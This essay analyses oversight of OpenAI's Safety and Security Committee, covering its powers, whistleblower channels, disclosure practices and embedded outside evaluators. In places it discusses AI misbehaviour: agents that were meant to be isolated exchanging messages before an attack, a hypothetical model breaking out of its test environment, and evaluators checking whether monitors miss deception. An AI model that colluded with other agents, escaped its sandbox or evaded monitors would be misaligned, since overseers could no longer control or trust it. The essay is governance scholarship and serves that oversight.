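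Since then, the SSC has gained the "expertise and assistance" that Christiano hopes to provide. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators could also help the committee considerably if it receives their findings directly. OpenAI does not appear to have announced full-time staff for the committee. In May 2024, it said it would retain outside experts, including the former cyber security officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support the committee's first review, but the company chose these advisers.

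The Foundation can afford specialist staff. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and twenty specialists at a generous $1 million each would cost 2% of that. Recruiting them would be harder, because few people can follow frontier research and AI companies compete to hire them.

Even one full-time analyst might have made a difference. If the analyst had read the incident log on Monday 29 June, two days after the alert, the committee would have had 12 days to ask why agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and to stop the test. This assumes that the log entry was clear and that the analyst would have recognized the alert's importance, which OpenAI's own responders missed. An analyst whose only job is to look for such warnings might do better than an on-call engineer who also has to keep the systems running.

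Oversight staff have drawbacks too. They are one more group with access to secrets, they take up engineers' time, and after a few years they may start to think like the people they monitor. The committee could limit these problems by keeping the team small, hiring partly from outside and giving it read-only access to records. If OpenAI has an internal audit unit, it could do part of this work.

### What US law gives an audit committee

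Congress faced a similar problem with company accounts. When Enron collapsed in 2001, a Stanford accounting professor chaired its audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. His expertise did not protect investors from the fraud. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress gave the audit committees of listed companies their own powers to obtain information. Section 301 bars stock exchanges from listing companies that fail to comply.

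| Power | Audit committee of a listed US company | The SSC, as far as the public knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring advisers | It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers when it thinks them necessary. | OpenAI has published no such right. |
| Funding | The company must pay for the auditor and the advisers, and the committee decides how much is appropriate. | The nonprofit can claim free services under paragraph 13. The committee has no known budget. |
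| Complaints | It must set up a way to receive complaints about accounting, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. | No channel that leads directly to the committee is publicly known. |
| Outside checks | It appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. | OpenAI made the agreements with the embedded evaluators. The committee's part in them is unclear. |

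The unpublished board document of September 2024 may give the SSC some of these powers. If it does, OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by releasing a page or two of it. But a board can usually take back a power it has granted, whereas a listed company can't simply remove one that the law requires.

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and would then have to give these powers to one of its committees. Paragraph 16 of the memorandum already requires the commercial company to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors, although Not For Private Gain could not confirm that it exists. After a listing, that committee would have a legal right to hire advisers at the company's expense and would have to take anonymous complaints about the accounts. These rules would not cover the SSC, so the directors who check OpenAI's revenue figures could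 be better equipped than those who check whether its models are safe.

Accountants have detailed standards and decades of practice, so an adviser can tell an audit committee fairly definitely whether the company broke a rule, but nobody can yet say as definitely whether a frontier model is safe enough. Even with their powers, audit committees still depend heavily on managers, and frauds have continued since 2002. But an SSC with similar powers could at least get a second opinion without asking the people whose work it doubts.

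### How employees can reach the board

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and some signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies hold important information about risks which they have little obligation to share, and that confidentiality agreements often keep employees from filling the gap. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

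1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and won't take away money that people have already earned because they criticised it.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An employee should be able to confirm that nobody can trace the report.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
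4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and the SSC. The hotline might not satisfy the signatories, who wanted reports to reach the board and an independent organisation. Employees can't easily verify that a company's own hotline is anonymous, and managers who run one can decide which reports the directors see.

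California has since written part of this into law. SB 53, its AI safety law, in effect since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

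SB 53 might not have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Its specific protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The responders who handled the June alert might count, but a researcher who noticed the message board in May might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, though it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. A danger reported under SB 53 must also involve a catastrophic risk, and few people would have said that an odd message board posed one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

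Quarterly reports are also slow. The events from 12 May to OpenAI's disclosure took ten weeks, so they could all have happened between two reports. The reports would probably go to the directors of the commercial company, because it develops the models. Kolter should see them under paragraph 10, but the other SSC members would see them only if they sat on that company's board or he shared them.

SB 53 does not protect employees who take confidential information to journalists or outside experts. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it accused them of sharing such information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers say they acted within the company's working norms. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. In its lawsuit, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging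 employees from raising safety concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

The SSC could set up its own reporting channel without waiting for legislation. An outside law firm could receive the reports, remove anything that identifies the sender and pass them to the chair within a day. Managers would learn of a report only if the committee chose to tell them. Some reports would be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so the committee would need staff to check them against the records. It could publish how many reports it received each year and how many led it to question a decision, without revealing their contents.

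## What the body must disclose

Unless somebody publishes evidence, outsiders can't easily tell a committee that has its own analysts and a firm veto from one that approves a few slides with little scrutiny. Companies don't have to publish much. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it really hard to know how well a company is governed.

### Four things that could be public

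People who ask for transparency may want any of four things, and each helps an outsider check different criteria:

| What could be public | Examples for the SSC | What an outsider could check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate and membership | The board document of September 2024, the contract with the approval right, members' outside interests | Independence, authority on paper, legal protection |
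| Resources | Number of staff, budget, rights to open records | Information and staff |
| Decisions with reasons | A notice that the committee approved, delayed or refused a model, and why | Authority in practice, and what the committee knew at the time |
| Disagreements and refusals | A dissenting vote, or a case where managers rejected the committee's advice | Whether authority and independence hold when managers object |

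Outside verification is missing from the right-hand column because a company could publish all four and still get some of it wrong.

Security is a poor reason for a committee to keep its mandate or the number of its staff private. A mandate describes what the committee may do and need not mention any particular model. Decisions and disagreements are harder to publish, because the reasons behind them may involve a weakness that someone could exploit.

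A sceptic would also want to see disagreements most of all, because a company can easily publish well-argued approvals to look careful.

Public promises are useful too, because outsiders can notice when a company doesn't keep them. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including ones for loss of control. The group thinks OpenAI may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is only an accusation, but the group could make it without access to OpenAI's records because the commitment was public.

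### The annual report under paragraph 17

OpenAI has promised one regular publication that could cover all four. Paragraph 17 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which is only one sentence long, requires the commercial company to provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission".

Paragraph 17 goes further than Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which requires a statement to stockholders only every two years and does not require the company to publish it. But the Delaware law is more specific about content. It requires the statement to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company did. Paragraph 17 has no such list and doesn't mention safety or the SSC.

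The phrase "demonstrate its progress" also assumes there has been progress. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the company could fill a report with medical research and free access to ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain expects the Foundation's grants to feature prominently, since OpenAI has been more willing to discuss them than any other part of the nonprofit's work. The SSC has no guaranteed place in the report because the commercial company writes it.

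The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but a natural reading is that it was due within a year of the restructuring, by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI could argue that "annually" refers to calendar years and that a report in early 2027 would be soon enough. Not For Private Gain had seen no report by early September, and searches up to early December found none. OpenAI may have published one under an unhelpful title, but it would be difficult to call a report "fully public" if people can't find it.

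Anthropic's comparable document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic plans to publish one every year. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Her first examples are about benefits, such as protein design and help with an Ebola outbreak, which is the emphasis critics fear from OpenAI. But the report ends with about two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A safety body with its own pages can at least contradict the company in the company's report. Paragraph 17 would allow OpenAI to give the SSC the same space.

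The Attorney General is entitled to more disclosure than the public. Besides getting the contract and the notices of changes to the SSC's authority, his office can meet senior people from the commercial company every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Paragraph 18 provides for these meetings but does not mention the SSC.

After a year of this arrangement, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public". Outsiders can't tell whether the meetings helped the state find out what was wrong, because neither side has published what they discussed or how often they met.

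### The eight requests

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for OpenAI's first report. There is no report to check against the list, so the table compares the topics with what OpenAI and others had made public elsewhere by early December 2026.

| Topic | What is public |
| --- | --- |
| 1. What counts as a "safety and security" decision | A partial definition in the memorandum, but not the contract |
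| 2. How and when the SSC has used its authority | Kolter's testimony about delays, without models, dates or reasons |
| 3. Resources for the SSC | No known figures for staff or budget |
| 4. How the SSC learned of incidents | Its oversight of the Hugging Face investigation, but not when it first heard of the problem |
| 5. How directors manage two loyalties | The rules and the training requirement, but no actual conflict and how a director handled it |
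| 6. How OpenAI would stop and assist a rival | The promise itself, but no plan |
| 7. Whether a stock market listing would affect the nonprofit's control | The present rules, but not the terms of a listing |
| 8. How the board decides that a director is independent | OpenAI's view that everyone except Altman is, but not the standard it used |

OpenAI has therefore not fully answered any of the eight, though it has partly answered most of them. Those answers tend to cover rules, and most of the missing information is about what people did.

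The body must disclose what its powers are, including the answers to the questions about scope and about a listing. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. This definition is slightly circular, because an issue counts once the committee takes it up, but managers can't tell from it what they have to bring to the committee.

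The question about a listing may be answered without an annual report. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that OpenAI confidentially filed a prospectus in June 2026. OpenAI must make the prospectus public before it sells shares, and investors can sue over material errors. But a prospectus is meant to tell investors what they are buying, and Anthropic's didn't make clear who can stop a dangerous release.

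**How the committee has used its powers.** Not For Private Gain asks when the SSC demanded safeguards or delayed a model, how OpenAI kept it informed of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and what the committee did in response. A list of dates would answer much of this. The committee would have to explain what it did next if managers told it about the June alert on 28 June, but managers would have to explain the delay if they told it on 21 July.

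The group asks for specific numbers on the body's funding, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology, so that people can track over time whether it can do its job. This is sensible, because a company can write "we provide extensive support" every year while the support shrinks.

**Whom the directors serve.** Not For Private Gain asks for OpenAI's standard for independence and the names of the directors on the committees that only independent directors may join. OpenAI could publish both quickly. The group also asks for incidents where a director's two roles conflicted, and how the director resolved them. That is probably the hardest request to meet, because few directors will volunteer an example that makes them look compromised. A count of how often directors stepped aside from a decision would be easier to get.

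The body must disclose whether OpenAI still stands by the promise in its Charter, a statement of its principles, to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The Charter suggests a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. Someone at OpenAI would have to make that estimate, and presumably someone else would have to check it, since the answer could require the company to stop competing. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, OpenAI should already have a plan for a rival getting there first.

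### What Meta's Oversight Board publishes

Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts, not AI models, but it is a useful comparison because it publishes much more than the SSC. Its charter, bylaws and members' names are public. Its full decisions set out the facts, Meta's arguments and the board's reasons. If members disagree, the decision can include the minority's view without naming anyone.

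Meta must normally carry out the board's ruling on a post within seven days. It may reject the board's broader policy recommendations, but it must reply to them publicly within 60 days.

Two cases show how disclosure helps outsiders. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Oversight Board reported that it had asked the company 46 questions, and that the company had refused to answer seven and only partially answered two. Readers learned that the board had incomplete information, and roughly what it was missing. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and urged it to suspend his accounts. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him, so outsiders could see that only the removal order had been binding.

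Disclosure is easier for the board because many people have usually seen a disputed post already, and explaining why it broke the rules doesn't help anyone attack a computer system. Anonymity also works better on a board with about 20 members. If the SSC published a minority opinion about losing control of AI, most readers would guess that Christiano wrote it. But a deadline for managers to answer the committee's recommendations in public would work at OpenAI too, as long as they could leave out technical details.

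### What the AI Safety Index can measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade AI companies. Sneha Revanur, one of the 2025 reviewers, founded Encode, one of the two groups behind Not For Private Gain. The index and the campaign are therefore not entirely separate sources of criticism.

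In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got an A− for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C− and Google DeepMind a D. The indicators covered a company's legal structure and mandate, whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, but it scored much lower than Anthropic, so the reviewers didn't simply reward disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, no company got more than a C+ overall. Both editions came out before the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's listing.

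The reviewers used public material and a voluntary questionnaire for companies, so a good grade could reflect either good governance or just a good description of it. Public descriptions can also be out of date. In August 2025 CNBC reported that xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status by May 2024, and few outsiders had noticed.

Readers can learn little from the governance indicators about whether a committee like the SSC has ever stopped a model. No company publishes that information, so the index could only mark every company down for the omission. If companies published their committees' decisions in a common format, the index could compare how the committees behave, which would be more informative than comparing their charters.

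### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify for unfixed security flaws, because people can use a description of what a monitor failed to catch to get past it.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information than companies suggest. OpenAI recently published measurements of how well its base models predict text, from GPT-3.5 onwards, to argue for an industry-wide limit on development. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually guard such figures closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. A competitor would learn much less from the number of times the SSC delayed a model. However, the figures OpenAI published supported its own proposal, and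 it might be less willing to publish figures that embarrass it.

The effect of publication on discussion is harder to judge. Members who expect to read their words in a newspaper may stop asking naive questions or changing their minds. There is some evidence from the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would be published after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared discussions before and after, and found that less experienced members came better prepared but also became more conformist. They judged the overall effect to be positive. Setting interest rates is very different from overseeing AI models, but the study suggests that publication can improve preparation as well as make people cautious.

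Lawsuits also give companies a reason to stay silent. California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the company's lawyers will worry that anything it says about its safeguards could be used as evidence. A committee that reports only what it decided and when runs less of this risk than a company that assures the public its models are safe.

### Delays, summaries and counts

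**Delayed publication** deals with most of the security problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Having a deadline matters more than its exact length, because without one publication can be put off indefinitely. OpenAI already accepts the general idea for its evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among the protocols. For the SSC, 90 days might be too short if a flaw lies in the model itself and OpenAI can't simply patch it. The committee could extend the deadline, provided it announced the extension.

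**Summaries** are available sooner, but whoever writes one decides what to leave out. If managers write it, outsiders again have to rely on the company's own account. The committee should write its own, and someone who has seen the full record, such as the Attorney General's office, could confirm that it isn't misleading.

**Counts** reveal the least about any model, but they can easily mislead. Published totals for the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government surveillance requests, show that it received almost 1,800 requests for electronic surveillance in 2012 and refused none. Critics therefore called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied that the figures left out requests the government had changed because of the court's questions. The court counted these for three months in 2013 and found that they made up 24.4% of all matters.

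The SSC would have the same problem. A count of formal requests for delay would leave out the models that, by Kolter's account, were late because the committee wanted more data. A better annual table would show how many models the committee reviewed, and how many it approved as proposed, approved with conditions, delayed or refused. It would also include delays caused by the committee's questions, and any case where managers went ahead against its advice. Outsiders couldn't tell important conditions from trivial ones by counts alone, so counts work best alongside summaries.

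### A notice that keeps the secret

Suppose that in February 2027 a new model breaks out of its test environment through an unknown flaw in software that many companies use to isolate programs. An attacker would want the name of the software, the type of flaw and the steps the model took. On 3 March the SSC refuses to approve the model's release. It privately warns the software's maker and publishes this notice:

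> On 3 March the Safety and Security Committee refused to approve the public release of Model X. In tests, the model acted outside the limits its testers had set, and the safeguards did not reliably stop it. Management had proposed a release with extra monitoring, which some committee members would have accepted. The committee will reconsider once an outside evaluator confirms that the model passes the test it failed in February. Until then, employees may use it only in isolated systems. By 1 June the committee will publish its technical reasons or explain why it still can't.

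The notice omits all three things the attacker wants. "Outside the limits" could describe anything from an unauthorised email to a break-in. Competitors learn that the model is late, but they would soon notice anyway. The notice also omits the vote count, because with five members it would be too easy to guess who voted which way. The June date gives the software's maker 90 days.

Outsiders learn that managers wanted to go ahead and the committee stopped them. They can also check later whether the outside evaluator confirmed the result before the release, and whether the technical reasons appeared on time.

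OpenAI has already published a reason for a delay in about this much detail. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The invented notice adds who made the decision, what managers had wanted and what would end the delay, none of which would help an attacker. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mint. If OpenAI had published a notice like this in September, outsiders could have asked whether the new version had passed the test that the old one failed.

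## Checks by outside evaluators

If OpenAI's managers tell the SSC that a model behaved well in training, the committee has little way to check. An embedded evaluator could read the training records and give both the committee and the public a second account. Evaluators can't stop a model, so their value to a safety body depends on what they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

### A second account of the facts

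OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments partly as a way to validate the company's own safety claims. They can also reveal facts a company has not published. In November 2026, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

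Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details of what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers therefore have an outsider's conclusion without much of the evidence, which is better than Anthropic's word alone but still requires them to trust METR.

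METR also has to trust the company to some extent, because it can only analyse the data the company gives it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. An evaluator with its own access to the systems would not have to wait for the company to provide transcripts.

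The amount of material was also a problem, and access alone would not have solved it. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Whom the evaluators answer to

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator that can penalise the bank, while embedded evaluators answer to an organisation that the AI company invited in. If the company ignores a warning, the evaluators can do little except publish it.

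OpenAI has said that Goodfire's assessment is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, as thezvi notes. Apollo Research and METR are supposed to inform the public as well. Press accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements mention no right for any evaluator to go directly to the board, the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The contracts may include one, and the SSC could also request an evaluator's findings under its existing right to demand reports.

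But the committee would have to know there was something to ask for. Suppose that, five weeks into its work, Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of deception. If Apollo had a direct line to Zico Kolter, it could call him that afternoon. Otherwise, it would tell its contacts at OpenAI, and Kolter would hear about it when they decided to brief him or when Apollo published its report months later.

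Letting evaluators report directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would also avoid most disputes over redactions. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep details of its training methods from the public, but the SSC's members already handle the company's secrets. They could read the full report while everyone else reads the redacted version. This would be a small concession for OpenAI, which already lets evaluators see its unreleased models.

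### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has asked for such a line. Its open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out what the signatories think an embedded evaluation needs in order to be credible:

1. **Independence.** An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, and it discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
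2. **Different viewpoints.** Companies should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. The evaluators should be free to tell others where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies. Companies may redact published findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
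4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods. Evaluators need some protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on after a critical report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff one-on-one. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

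More than 100 people signed at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and more than 200 had signed by mid-October. Some signatories, such as Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, work for organisations that now assess OpenAI. They know from experience where companies obstruct evaluators, but they also benefit if companies give evaluators secure funding and more work.

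The third condition is weaker than it looks because it lets companies redact intellectual property. A company could therefore withhold details of how it trains a model, which are often its most valuable secret and may also be the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have made different arrangements with outside evaluators. The terms below come from the organisations' announcements, some as reported by thezvi, Clubic, Mother Jones, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

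| Evaluator | Access | Staff contact | Publication | Payment | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Office space, company hardware and roughly the systems that Anthropic's risk assessors use. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague. | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. | None, by METR's own rule | No end date known |
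| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report | Not known | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not known | Not known; Anthropic may widen the role after the review |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Planned work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Not known | Still under discussion in October | Not known | Not known |
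| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not known | Allowed, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None, by METR's own rule | Not known |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, data and training results for agreed claims, models and periods | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. Apollo can suggest others. | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. | Not known | Four months, with six people |
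| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Not known | Six weeks, and perhaps eight more in early 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, to monitor and debug training runs | Not known | Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses. | Not known | Not known |

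METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions, at least as Anthropic describes it. METR can report on incidents and company practices as well as models. The ban on sharing details of model architecture is a gap, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

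Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and the others have much less access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators get less information, look into narrow questions and need permission to publish. It is checking a chapter that Anthropic wrote, so for now it is reviewing Anthropic's account more than providing evidence of its own.

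OpenAI has embedded four organisations at once, which fits the Forum's second condition well, but each has a narrow task. Their initial assessments all concern alignment and safeguards. None covers biological weapons, even though the SSC has no known specialist in biology. thezvi points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is probably the check a committee that depends on managers most needs from an outsider. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". A possible second assessment by Transluce would go a little further by including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

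Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the pilot. The right matters because Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also excludes true statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify, in which case readers would learn only that something is missing.

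The pilots' short length is another limitation. Major models come out roughly every 110 days by one estimate, so Apollo's four-month pilot covers about one release. A company could be careful during the pilot and less careful afterwards. METR's placement at Anthropic may last longer, but Anthropic has not publicly committed to a minimum term.

The payment column is mostly empty because only METR's payment arrangements are clear. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it model access and tokens, effectively for free. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew them would probably make METR's work harder without reducing its income.

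### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Anthropic promised evaluators the access an employee has, and then, on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, many safety researchers thought it had broken that promise.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained about the limits on evaluators' access to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the Apollo team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx thought only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She also complained that none of the four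 can use Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's employees talk to each other.

Pre-approval probably doesn't stop Apollo from getting the technical explanations it needs, since OpenAI has good reason to approve the people who ran the training. But it makes Apollo less likely to hear something unexpected. For example, the on-call staff who handled the June alert before the Hugging Face attack would not be obvious choices for a list of experts on training incentives. An employee with bad news would also have to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation.

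Slack messages matter for a similar reason. People write a safety document after they have settled on an account of what happened, while their messages show what they thought at the time. The messages also include a lot of private and irrelevant material, so a company could reasonably exclude some channels, but OpenAI's evaluators don't have access to any.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which matter most for the safety claims in question.

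This is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised access like an employee's, and Transluce has said that its pilot does not offer that. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which are vaguer than Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention that promise.

In early December the dispute extended to the scope of Apollo's evaluation. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said that the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far,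 along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the exchange.

The two descriptions may be of the same thing. The run that Chen mentioned is a reinforcement learning run, which is one part of how OpenAI trains one model, however large the run is. Whether that is enough depends on what Apollo has to establish. Apollo is supposed to assess four claims:

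- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way towards it, someone could detect that reasoning.

Records of a single run could help a lot in checking the first claim, but only for that one model. They provide almost no evidence about the third, because a model can behave well in training and badly when employees use it. OpenAI's best answer is that the assessment has two stages and Apollo is involved only in the first. If the records of internal use arrive in the second stage, Meinke's complaint will have been partly about timing.

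Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the two disagree. Nightingale's researchers think the present access is insufficient, and expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Readers would still learn something from such a report, but OpenAI could then have its models "independently assessed" without anyone finding out whether they are safe. It therefore matters a lot whether Apollo explains clearly what it could not see.

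### Who controls what evaluators publish

The companies also promised that evaluators could publish freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In an October article that The Indian Express carried, Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take what they learned to a competitor. Ideas included having company employees watch the evaluators work and stopping an evaluator from working inside two companies at the same time. One of the sources said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

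Anthropic responded that the report did not describe all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

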